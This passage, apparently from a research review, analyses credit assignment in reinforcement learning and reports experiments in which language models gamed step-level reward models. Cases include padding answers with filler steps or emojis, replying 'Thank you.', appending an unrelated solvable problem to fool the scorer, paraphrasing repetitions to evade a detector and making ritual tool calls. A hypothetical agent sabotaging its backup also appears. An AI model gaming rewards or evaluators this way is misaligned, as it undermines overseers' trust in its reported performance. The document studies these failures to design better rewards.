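The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only as much long-term planning as the overseer can recognise in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the value of a step that looks pointless but turns out to be essential, whereas MONA cannot unless the overseer sees the point of it. Designers could try to fix this by letting overseers approve whatever kinds of step have led to high rewards in the past, but that would bring back the original problem, because the model could again be rewarded for writing easy tests.

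MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from learning steps that the overseer wrongly believes are useful. A formatting check or a needless reinstallation can look like good practice, and if the overseer approves of it every time, the agent will learn to do it routinely.

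## Experiments in simulated tasks where the true causes are known

An overseer can approve useless steps because in most real tasks nobody knows for certain which steps helped. In a small simulated world, the experimenter knows because they wrote the rules. They can also return to any moment of an episode, change one action and replay the rest with the same chance events.

Repeating an episode with the same chance events can remove a lot of noise. Li and colleagues give a one-step example in which a coin toss adds 0 or 100 points and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. Across separate episodes, the 100-point swings hide the action's effect. If the experimenter repeats an episode with the same toss and the other action, the two results always differ by exactly 1.

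### Skill or luck

Li and colleagues' main test, presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, is a 100-step task with two possible actions at each step. The first action takes the agent to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The actions in between have no effect. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right last action, which earns about twice what the luck branch earns on average.

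An agent that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch. Choosing the skill branch therefore doesn't improve its chances until it has learned the right last action, which it can learn only by visiting that branch.

Li and colleagues first plotted the credit that different rules give under this random policy. Only the advantage and their own Shapley values gave zero to the last action on the luck branch. COCOA, another rule they compared, should also have given zero there, because a reward of 1 is equally likely after either action and COCOA's formula, q/v − 1, is then exactly zero. A table in the same paper, for a different task, also lists COCOA as giving no credit to irrelevant actions. The nonzero credit in the plot may come from how Li and colleagues estimated or displayed the rule.

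Their Shapley rule was the only one that gave the first action more credit in a successful skill episode than on the luck branch. Without discounting, the first action in a successful skill episode gets 1/8 and the last gets 3/8. The advantage of the first action is zero, because both branches are equally good for an agent that acts at random. The Shapley credit and the advantage still agree on average, because the first action's Shapley credit is −1/8 when the agent picks the wrong last action, which cancels the 1/8 from the successes.

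Li and colleagues then trained agents with their method and ten others, including REINFORCE, PPO, CCA, COCOA and two forms of hindsight credit assignment (HCA). They added random noise to every reward, with a standard deviation of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100, and ran each condition 50 times for up to 3,000 episodes. A run succeeded if the agent's probability of choosing the best action stayed above 90% for 200 episodes in a row, in every state where the choice mattered.

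Without noise, several of the older methods matched or beat the Shapley method. Li and colleagues attribute the Shapley method's small shortfall to using only one simulated replay per episode. With a noise level of 3, it beat all the others, and REINFORCE and PPO failed.

Because a noise level of 3 affects all 100 steps, the return of an episode has a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by at most 0.5. An agent that judged the first action by returns alone would need about 26,000 episodes on each branch for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

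Li and colleagues' explanation is that the noise cancels when they compare an episode with its replay. This is convincing for actions that keep the agent on the same branch. But by their stated rule, the simulation draws new noise whenever the state or action differs from the recorded one, and switching branches changes every later state, so the comparison between branches should be as noisy as before. Either the simulator reused the noise across branches, which goes beyond the stated rule, or some other part of the method helped the agent choose the right branch.

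HCA failed even without noise. Li and colleagues attribute this to both branches ending in the same observation. For the form of HCA that uses a later state, a final state that looks the same on both branches carries no information about the first action. The explanation fits the return-based form less well, because at the start of training its formula gives 0.5 to the right last action on the skill branch and 0 to the wrong one, which should still push the agent in the right direction.

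A simpler task in the same paper has 100 steps, of which only the first matters, and a noise level of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the Shapley method always succeeded, REINFORCE succeeded about 58% of the time, and PPO succeeded about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues describe REINFORCE as drifting at random, which leads it to the right choice roughly half the time. Such drift can also leave an agent with a useless habit.

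None of these results shows whether causal credit prevents rituals. In the skill-or-luck task, the actions between the first and the last do not affect either branch and are not part of the test for success. An agent could finish training with a fixed habit at each of those steps and still count as a success.

### Chains in which every step is necessary

The second training task, the *combinatorial lock*, is a chain of 5 to 25 positions. At each position, the agent can take the correct action, which moves it forward one position and earns nothing, or a shortcut, which ends the episode. After discounting, a shortcut from any position is worth about half the full reward. The agent earns the full reward only if it takes the correct action at every position, so this is the joint case with up to 25 necessary steps.

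For an agent that acts at random, the first correct action has a tiny advantage, about 0.00001 at length 15, because the agent will almost certainly take a shortcut later. To separate learning from exploration, Li and colleagues started every run with one complete successful episode in memory, so the agent did not have to discover the solution.

With 20 runs at each length and up to 10,000 episodes per run, every older method failed by length 15. Only the Shapley method worked beyond length 10, and it needed roughly the same number of episodes at each length. But it did so only with a memory that most often replays episodes containing high-credit actions. Shapley credit without that memory failed, and so did PPO with it. Even the combination did worse on the longest chains. When the simulation replaces several actions at random, it almost always breaks the sequence, so most simulated replays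 provide little information about any single step.

For each real episode, the method simulated 16 altered ones, so it used 17 times as many steps per episode as the competing methods. Li and colleagues say that it did better by number of episodes but not by total amount of simulation. In the skill-or-luck task, the method simulated only one altered episode for each real one and needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the competing methods, so it used at most half as many steps in total.

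In both tasks, the older methods never restarted an episode partway through, although one can estimate an ordinary advantage that way with the same simulator. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of dividing credit by the Shapley formula from the benefit of replaying episodes.

In the key-and-door maze, Li and colleagues calculated credits for one perfect run without training an agent. Picking up the key earned no immediate reward, but it got about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. This was true with both the random default and the navigator.

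The choice of default mattered more for the moves after the door. With the random agent as the default, moves closer to the goal got less credit, because even a random agent sometimes reaches a nearby goal by chance. With the navigator as the default, the moves after the door lost almost all their credit.

Li and colleagues calculated these credits by averaging 4,096 simulated replays, compared with 1 or 16 per episode in training. The credits show what the method is meant to estimate, but the agents learned from much noisier estimates.

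### Earlier tests

Harutyunyan and colleagues built three small tasks to test HCA. In the first, a long path and a shortcut both lead to the end. HCA quickly shifted the agent towards the shortcut, and it helped most when the agent had mainly been taking the long path. In the second, the first decision matters most even though it is furthest from the reward. The third offers a choice between two states whose rewards average 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the worse state gives the higher reward in about a third of comparisons.

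*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) repeated the first two tasks and found that HCA was slow to assign useful credit when its estimate of the hindsight probabilities lagged behind the agent's changing policy.

A lagging estimate can also give nonzero credit to steps that do nothing. Suppose an agent used to run a formatting check in 50% of episodes and now runs it in 60%. The check has no effect, so the up-to-date hindsight probability is also 60%, and the return-based formula gives it zero credit. If the estimate is still 50%, the check gets 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2 in a successful episode.

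Mesnard and colleagues designed CCA to separate skill from luck, and Meulemans and colleagues designed COCOA for rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. In tasks small enough to calculate the true policy gradient, Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA's estimates had less bias and variance than HCA's. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) attributes this to COCOA using the rewarding event as the outcome, which reduces spurious credit. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, however, both CCA and COCOA did worse when the rewards were noisy, and neither learned the longer locks.

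Foerster and colleagues tested COMA, their credit rule for teams, in small StarCraft battles in which each unit acted on its own limited view. It improved average performance over other methods of the same type. Nobody knows how much each unit contributed in these battles, so the result shows that the credit was useful for training but not that it was accurate.

### Causes of defeat in a card game

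Triantafyllou and colleagues compared definitions of cause without training any agents. They used a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round a prize card turns up, all four play a card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two agents on one team followed fixed rules, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games the agents failed to win and searched for the choices that caused the failure.

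The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-card game, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and all four players matched every prize, so the game ended 0–0. The researchers' own definition gave 19 combinations of a cause and the circumstances that reveal it, each a minimal set of changed choices that would have won the game.

They then counted how often the older definitions broke the two properties they had proposed. The first, counterfactual eligibility, excludes choices that the agent would have made with different information. The two agents make 12 choices in total in a six-card game. In at least half of these games, the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of the 12, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more.

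The but-for test always satisfies the second property, which rules out needlessly large combinations of cause and circumstances. In most of the six-card games, at least 13 causes met the Halpern–Pearl definition, and four or more of them violated this property. Requiring as few circumstances as possible removed many of these violations but not all.

The rules of the game help explain the first set of violations. A player who plays a different card in round one holds a different hand in every later round, and therefore has different information. So if a cause includes two choices by the same player, the later one is usually ineligible. Similarly, when a language model can see its whole transcript, changing one step changes the information available at every later step. Definitions that ignore this are likely to mislabel steps in agent transcripts too.

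"Wrongly" here means violating two properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose by considering examples such as the assassin with two chances to poison a drink. Someone who rejects their judgments about those examples would not count the violations as errors.

Correcting these violations changed responsibility by 50% to 112%. Each figure adds the changes for both agents, whose responsibility can each change by at most 100%, and comes from the most extreme game for that measure, so the typical error is smaller. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility was the most sensitive measure when the researchers corrected for the first property. When they corrected the Halpern–Pearl definition for the second property, it changed in only one of the 250 games.

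### Training agents on blame

Some researchers have built blame or actual causation into the reward. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent to go camping in a dry forest. The agent earns 10 points for camping at a safe spot and 20 for camping at an easier but unsafe one, where its campfire burns down the forest. It loses 100 points if the forest burns. A pyromaniac also has a 10% chance of setting the forest alight at each step. Because the forest eventually burns whatever the agent does, camping unsafely earns −80 in total and camping safely earns −90, so an ordinary learning agent camps unsafely.

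Herlau changed the reward so that the agent pays for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame. When the forest burns, the program lists the causes using an early version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. For each one, it estimates how much sooner the agent made it happen:

blame = 1 − (expected time to the event after this action) / (longest expected time the agent could have secured)

The unsafe campfire got a blame score of 0.989, and the pyromaniac's fire got 0.002. With these scores, camping unsafely is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 to the agent, and camping safely is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The 50 agents trained this way earned −90.0 on average by the original rewards, which means they camped safely, while ordinary agents earned −80.0. When the agent's actions did not always take effect, the blame score for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, but the agents still mostly camped safely.

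This task contains true preemption, because the campfire burns the forest before the pyromaniac can. The forest would have burned without the unsafe camper, so the but-for test does not count the camper as a cause, but the Halpern–Pearl definition does. However, Herlau gave the agent the causal model in advance, and the model had only a handful of variables.

The same idea is less attractive for good outcomes. Just as the camping agent gives up 10 points to avoid causing a fire that will happen anyway, an agent rewarded for causing success would have a reason to give up 10 points to cause a success that was already certain. A coding agent might rush to fix a bug that another agent was about to fix, because only the agent that fixes it first is the cause. Measuring blame by how much sooner an action makes something happen would strengthen this incentive.

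Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, used blame to work out which changes in a game the agent had controlled. They compared the effect of an action with the average effect of all the actions available, and trained a network to estimate the difference. They rejected two simple tests. The first counts anything a different action would have changed as under the agent's control, so an agent standing beside a box controls it without touching it, because it could have pushed the box. The second compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent that stands still beside a bomb is not to blame for its injuries.

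They scored the network on how well its output identified changes the agent had controlled, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For boxes the agent pushed, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.32 for an earlier method that learns by predicting the agent's actions. For distant lights the agent switched on with a button, the scores were 0.93 and 0.41.

Corcoll and colleagues also used the network to encourage exploration, giving the agent a bonus for reaching new states through its own actions. In a puzzle where the agent had to push boxes to matching blocks, PPO alone did not learn the task in the time allowed. With a bonus based on action prediction, the agent learned to place one box, and with the bonus based on blame, it scored much higher. The bonus is smaller when the agent returns to a state it has already visited in the episode, so the agent gains little by pushing a box back and forth. This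 method turns credit into reward, but only for having an effect, whether or not the effect is useful.

The Shapley method spreads credit over every step that influenced the outcome. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, from October 2026, instead marks each step as important or unimportant and gives no credit to the unimportant ones. Its simplest form relies on frequency counts that it updates as the agent acts, and needs no model of what would have happened otherwise. These counts take little compute, but they can distinguish a formatting check from the fix it accompanies only if the agent sometimes does one without the other.

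### Tasks with a backup

Most of these tasks contain no redundant steps and no preemption. On the skill branch, success requires the right last action, and in the lock, every action is necessary. The key-and-door maze has only one key, and the agent needs it. The task with the long path and the shortcut comes closer, because the long path is a backup for an agent that misses the shortcut, but it is a worse route. In the card game, players respond to changed circumstances, but nobody trained an agent on the resulting credit. The camping task has a reliable backup, but the outcome is a disaster that the agent should avoid causing.

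Adding a second key to the maze would make it a test of preemption. Suppose the agent always fetches the second key if it misses the first. Picking up the first key then has an advantage of zero, like the coding agent's first fix. Training on the advantage would not reinforce picking up the first key, so the agent might come to rely on the second. The experimenter could then remove the second key and see whether the agent still succeeds.

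The same maze could test whether agents learn to sabotage their backups. If the designers rewarded the agent with the difference that re-run ablation measures, destroying the second key would raise the reward for picking up the first from 0 to 1. The theory predicts that an agent would learn to destroy the second key if it could, but none of these experiments allowed that.

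## Experiments in which language models were rewarded for each step

Researchers who want to reward each line of a language model's reasoning usually train a second language model, called a *process reward model*, to score the lines. These models are useful for picking the best of many finished solutions. But when researchers added the scores to the reward, the language models being trained often learned to write steps that scored well but did not help solve the problem.

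### How a model learns to score steps

A scorer learns from solutions in which each step has a label. People can supply the labels, but this is expensive. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems. The labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it helped. For example, the line "We must first understand the problem" contains no error, so it counts as correct in any solution.

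A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution several times from just after the step. The label can be the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or simply whether any of them does. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran eight continuations and labelled a step correct if at least one succeeded. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of that label is:

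1 − (1 − p)⁸

If p is 0.25 after a step, the step has a 90% chance of getting the label, whether it was an empty step that left p unchanged or a blunder that cut p from 0.9.

Using the share itself avoids this distortion, but the share estimates the value of the state after the step rather than the step's advantage. Once the coding agent has applied a working fix, its chance of success is close to 1, so a formatting check at that point would also score close to 1.

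Rahman and colleagues used a third method, in which a language model checked each solution 16 times and the majority decided the label of each step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the checker the right answer produced slightly worse scorers than majority voting. The checker then tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and to fail sound steps in solutions that didn't.

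Rewards built on such scores can fail for three reasons, which need different remedies:

- **Credit for accompaniment.** The score is accurate about what it measures, such as correctness, but the step contributed nothing. The designers need to measure something else.
- **A scoring error.** The scorer gives a high score to a step that is bad by the scorer's own standard. The designers need a better scorer, or a check against true answers.
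- **An arithmetic feature of the reward.** The formula that combines the scores makes it profitable to change the number of steps. The designers need a different formula, and even a perfect scorer would not help.

### Adding up the scores

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward was:

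reward = 5 (if the answer is right) + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

Here r₁ to r_K are the scores of the steps, each between 0 and 1. The model began to write many short steps, and later wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. One solution opened with headings such as "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and went on to "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The whole solution's return was 146.42. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. It reached 30.6% when the researchers rewarded only right answers.

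Gao and colleagues blame the scorer for failing to recognise meaningless steps, but in their example it did give the filler low scores. Forty filler steps at 0.13 each still add up to 5.2, more than the reward for a right answer, so that part of the failure came from summing small positive scores. The high scores for the headings are better described as credit for accompanying good outcomes, since good solutions also contain such lines and nothing in them is false.

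Normalising the scores only delayed the problem, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Two other changes worked better. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive that remains:

clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)

If η is 0.9, a filler step that scores 0.13 lowers the total reward by 0.77, and a step that scores 0.95 leaves it unchanged. An extra step can therefore never raise the total. However, Clip does not penalize useless steps that score above the threshold, so it does not train the model to drop them.

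The second change, *Delta*, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer. In a solution with four steps, the step rewards add up to:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

Inserting more steps after the first leaves this total unchanged.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, trains each step on the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the outcome reward. A step's score therefore affects only that step, as it does when credit is used as an estimate, and earlier steps are not rewarded for leading to more steps. But a useless step that scores higher than the alternatives still becomes more likely. Potential-based shaping avoids this because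 its extra rewards from a step onward add up to the same number whatever the model writes next.

### Taking the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up scores is the main cause of the trouble. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead:

return from step t = min(r_t, …, r_n)

Another method gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. Because it uses the minimum score rather than the sum, adding steps can't raise the reward. Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, accuracy rose to 49.3%.

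They describe three ways their models exploited the scores. When the reward was the sum of the scores, one model learned to plan without solving the problem. Asked to calculate a trigonometric expression, it described seven stages of work, ending with adding up the results, but never calculated anything. Planning lines rarely contain mistakes and calculations sometimes do, so the sum made planning more likely and calculating less likely. Using the sum therefore worsened the problem of rewarding steps that accompany good outcomes without causing them.

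In another version, the model wrote its whole solution as one step. The scorer treated each blank line as the end of a step, and the model stopped leaving blank lines. This was an advantage because the baseline subtracted an average score from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more than one with fewer steps and the same total score. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by calculating the baseline over tokens, with a fixed maximum length.

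The third exploit was to write almost nothing. Models replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The scorer reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that nothing followed. Using the minimum score doesn't prevent this scoring error, because a response with one high-scoring line has a high minimum. The exploit appeared in every run that relied on the scores alone, and began at update 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues plot. A run that also rewarded correct answers on 800 of its 8,000 problems remained stable.

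Verified answers did not always prevent a collapse. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues kept the verified answers but doubled the weight on the step scores. Up to update 360, only responses with wrong answers were highly repetitive. At update 361, some long, repetitive responses passed the answer check and earned the full reward. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

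The answer check correctly compared the final answer with the right one, but the outcome reward gave the repeated lines the same credit as the lines that solved the problem. The repeated lines were therefore rewarded for accompanying a good outcome, which also happens with GRPO. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward when a program detected repeated text. The model then learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. This new failure was a scoring error, because the program missed the repetition.

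### Splitting and merging steps

An average can't grow without limit as a sum can, but it can still reward extra steps. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number the scorer marks correct, and y is 1 if the scorer accepts the whole solution. Solutions in the wrong format earned nothing. If the scorer rejects one of five steps, the first term is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the other four steps into 19, the term rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the mistake is still there.

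The model learned to split its work into more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with the same correct answer. The longer solution used separate steps to explain the notation and restate the question. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. The formula's arithmetic causes the failure, which would occur even if the scorer judged every step correctly.

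Another formula had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The formula gave each correct step 1/n and each incorrect step −1/n, where n is the number of steps in the attempt, then subtracted the average over all steps in all attempts at the problem. Suppose there are two attempts, one with a single step and one with ten, and every step is correct. The average over the 11 steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step gets 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Each of the ten steps gets 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the longer solution gets about −0.82 in total despite containing no mistakes. The formula then divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.

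A third formula, *Selective Advantage*, gives credit only to steps whose label agrees with the result, meaning steps labelled correct in solutions that do better than average and steps labelled incorrect in solutions that do worse. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. Rahman and colleagues found that the scorer's error grew with the number of steps and that it missed most mistakes in long solutions, so the formula had little left to filter out.

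They also found a scoring error that did not depend on rewarding steps. When the reward was only the scorer's final verdict and the format was unrestricted, models attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one they could solve. The scorer gave full marks based on the appended problem, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. This happened within 100 updates with scorers that checked each step, and after about 400 with one that checked only the answer. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

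### Tying the scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed step scores that combine into the chance of a right answer. Their method is called conditional reward modelling. The scorer estimates h_t, the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The chance that the whole solution is right is the product of all the terms (1 − h_t), and logarithms turn this product into a sum:

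reward for step t = log(1 − h_t)

total reward = log(estimated chance that the answer is right)

No step can earn more than zero, so adding steps can't increase the total reward. Splitting a step in two doesn't increase it either, provided the halves together are as likely to contain the mistake as the original step.

Zhang and colleagues scored repetition from 0 to 1 by counting repeated two-word and three-word sequences in each response. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary process reward model and, separately, with one that learns to rank steps. In both cases, the reward rose while repetition approached 1 and accuracy fell. They did not see this pattern with conditional rewards.

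They also tried rewarding 1 − h_t, which uses the same scorer without the logarithm. Removing the logarithm lowered accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 77.8% to 71.4%. Responses also became very short, although a positive reward for every harmless step should make them longer. Something else in the training, possibly the baseline, must have favoured short responses.

Taking the logarithm of an ordinary model's scores also failed, with the same result of 71.4%. The product of those scores isn't the chance of success. If ten sound steps each score 0.9, the product is 0.35, so the formula penalises a long solution even if it is correct.

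Zhang and colleagues justify their reward with the theorem on potential-based shaping, but the theorem only guarantees that adding a shaping reward to an existing outcome reward doesn't change which policies are best, and only if the potential ends at zero. When they train without verified answers, there is no other reward, and the final potential is the scorer's estimate that the answer is right. The model therefore learns to maximise that estimate, so the method is only as reliable as the scorer.

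The method also can't identify which steps contributed. If the coding agent's fix and its formatting check are both free of mistakes, each gets a reward of about zero, even though only the fix solved the problem. Conditional rewards and Clip both have this limitation, though they penalise errors, which is useful in training.

Another way to tie steps to outcomes is to reward good steps only when the outcome is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did this for models that decide which of two responses is better. Such a model can be right by luck because there are only two possible verdicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases where its verdict was right, while right answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. Rewarding only the verdict would therefore reinforce many flawed critiques.

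Wang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique matched a person's. Both models they tested did better with this reward than with one for the verdict alone. The bonus has a fixed size, so a model can't increase it by adding more points. Their measure of the match also penalises irrelevant points, because counting only how many of the person's points the model had found was prone to exploitation.

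### How much the repaired rewards help

The reported accuracies give some support to the view that these failures came from carelessly designed formulas, and that step rewards improve training once designers limit them or tie them to outcomes. The first row of the table shows accuracy on the MATH test, and the other rows show averages over five or six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Model | Right answers only | Scorer only | Both |
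|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta (Gao and colleagues) | Qwen2-1.5B | 30.6% | – | 31.4% |
| Minimum (Cheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Minimum (Cheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Final verdict (Rahman and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9% | 47.4% | – |
| Conditional (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7% | 48.5% | 49.7% |

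The gains from Clip and Delta are small. Across six models, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose its most likely next token, and from +0.4 to +1.8 when it sampled at random.

The largest gain from the minimum, 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average gain was 0.6 points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because accuracy rose on four of the five benchmarks and stayed the same on the fifth. Cheng and colleagues also report that training with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

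Conditional rewards did better than verified answers on all six benchmarks. The biggest gain was on a 30-problem competition, where accuracy was 30% with verified answers, 43.3% with conditional rewards and 33.3% with both. Adding verified answers to conditional rewards lowered the score by three problems, even though those answers are accurate, which suggests that chance plays a large part in the 43.3% result.

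Rahman and colleagues used a scorer that examined each step before reaching a verdict, but the verdict alone determined the reward, and every token got the same credit. Their result is therefore not evidence for step rewards. Selective Advantage is better evidence because it uses the label of each step. On three benchmarks it reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the verdict was the reward.

So limited step rewards can speed up training and sometimes improve the result. Accuracy can't show whether a model still writes useless steps, because they don't necessarily make its answers wrong.

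### Agents rewarded for using tools

In 2026, researchers reported similar problems with agents that call tools such as search engines and calculators. A common reward counts how many of the calls on a reference list the agent made. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that this encourages extra calls, because each one is another chance to match the list and carries no penalty. It proposes penalizing calls beyond a budget.

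Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained agents to answer chemistry questions that need about three calls on average. Among the failures they attribute to particular reward designs are agents that made masses of calls and agents that never finished. One of their remedies is the F1 score, which combines the share of required calls that the agent made (recall) with the share of its calls that were required (precision):

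F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that makes 18 calls, including all three required ones, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.29, so rewarding F1 instead of recall penalizes extra calls. But F1 requires a reference list of calls, and an agent that solves the problem by a different route loses reward for calls that worked.

*S1-VL* (2026) describes the opposite failure in a model that reasons about images. The model got a perfect tool score if it made no calls, so it stopped using tools. The revised reward gives full marks for one call, fewer for two or more, and zero for no calls. This stopped the model from avoiding tools, but it also gives the model an incentive to make one call even when the problem needs none.

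In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward depends on a language model that judges whether the agent worked in a desirable way, for example by repeatedly fixing a program and testing it again. An agent can get this part of the reward by running the same test command several times without fixing anything, a related behaviour that the paper calls "ritualistic". To discourage this, a separate program subtracts a point for each step with a repeated or empty command. It never adds points, so the agent can't use it to increase its reward.

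Useless tool calls can also arise when the reward depends only on the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one experiment, they added a meaningless tag, resembling a label from a web index, to every factual question. When they added the tag to grade-school mathematics problems after training, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

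Searching helped with the factual questions, whereas the tag only accompanied the questions that needed a search. The outcome reward gave the agent no incentive to distinguish the tag from the need to search. Programming tags on the mathematics problems had little effect. Yang and colleagues observed that the agent improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics, so it may pick up a false cue only for a tool it has learned to use well. The tag's wording also mattered, since programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

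Subtracting 0.5 for each unnecessary call reduced searches on the tagged problems to 0.2%. Accuracy on those problems was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty. A call counted as unnecessary if a language model judged that a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. This is a form of the but-for test, so if a search and a short program would each answer a question, the agent loses 0.5 whichever it uses.

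## Experiments with counterfactual credit in language-model training

The penalty for unnecessary searches relied on a language model to judge whether a question needed the tool. A training scheme can instead test whether a step is needed by removing or changing it and measuring how often the model still succeeds. The methods differ in what replaces the step and in whether the model has a chance to compensate for its loss.

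### Restarting partway through a solution

VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a version of PPO that estimates value by having the model write several endings from each point between steps, instead of using a network to predict it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, describe a step's credit as the change in the success rate of these endings from before the step to after it, which estimates the advantage. Zhang's survey gives a different formula, the episode's own reward minus the success rate before the step. The two formulas agree on average but can differ in any one episode. If the chance of success is 60% both before and after a formatting check, the first formula gives the check zero credit, while the second gives it 0.4 when the episode succeeds and −0.6 when it fails.

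VinePPO uses this credit only as an estimate of the advantage. Like the advantage, the credit is zero for a step, such as a fix with a reliable backup, if the model would always recover from losing that step.

The extra runs take a lot of compute and still leave the credit estimates noisy. Suppose reading the right file raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and each rate is estimated from eight runs. The estimated credit then has a standard deviation of about 0.24, more than the true credit of 0.2. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, calculating credit this way made each training iteration about five times slower. On a puzzle that the model could already solve 20% of the time, VinePPO and a variant of GRPO both learned the task, but VinePPO needed fewer iterations.

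Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained a separate model to predict this kind of credit. Earlier automatic scorers had predicted the raw chance of success after a step, and had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. That chance depends on both the quality of the step and the quality of the position it started from. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% and another raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that keeps the partial solution with the highest chance of success will keep the first, even though its latest step made success less likely.

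They also argue against measuring progress with the model being trained. The policy gradient already uses that model's advantages, so adding α times the same advantages multiplies every update by 1 + α and leaves its direction unchanged. They instead measure progress with a second policy, the *prover*, which finishes the partial solutions. A prover that can succeed from anywhere, or one that always fails, gives every step a credit of about zero. A useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and it can be weaker than the model being trained.

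One such prover makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover's chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With K = 4, a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the prover's chance of success from 0.34 to 0.59, so it earns a credit of 0.25. A step that raises p from 0.6 to 0.8 earns only 0.02. The prover in effect has four attempts at each problem, so steps earn little credit on problems it would solve anyway.

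Setlur and colleagues call these scores rewards, but training uses them in much the same way as an estimate, because a step gets credit only for its own progress:

credit of a step = expected outcome after it + α · prover's progress at that step

If each step had also been credited with progress at later steps, the intermediate scores would have cancelled out, as in potential-based shaping, and the prover would not have changed the average direction of learning. Counting only the step's own progress lets the prover influence learning, but it also means that a step can earn credit for helping the prover even when it does not help the model.

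In experiments, Google's Gemma 2 models were more than 6% more accurate when trained with these scores than with a learned outcome reward, and they used samples five to six times as efficiently.

### Restarting at a mistake

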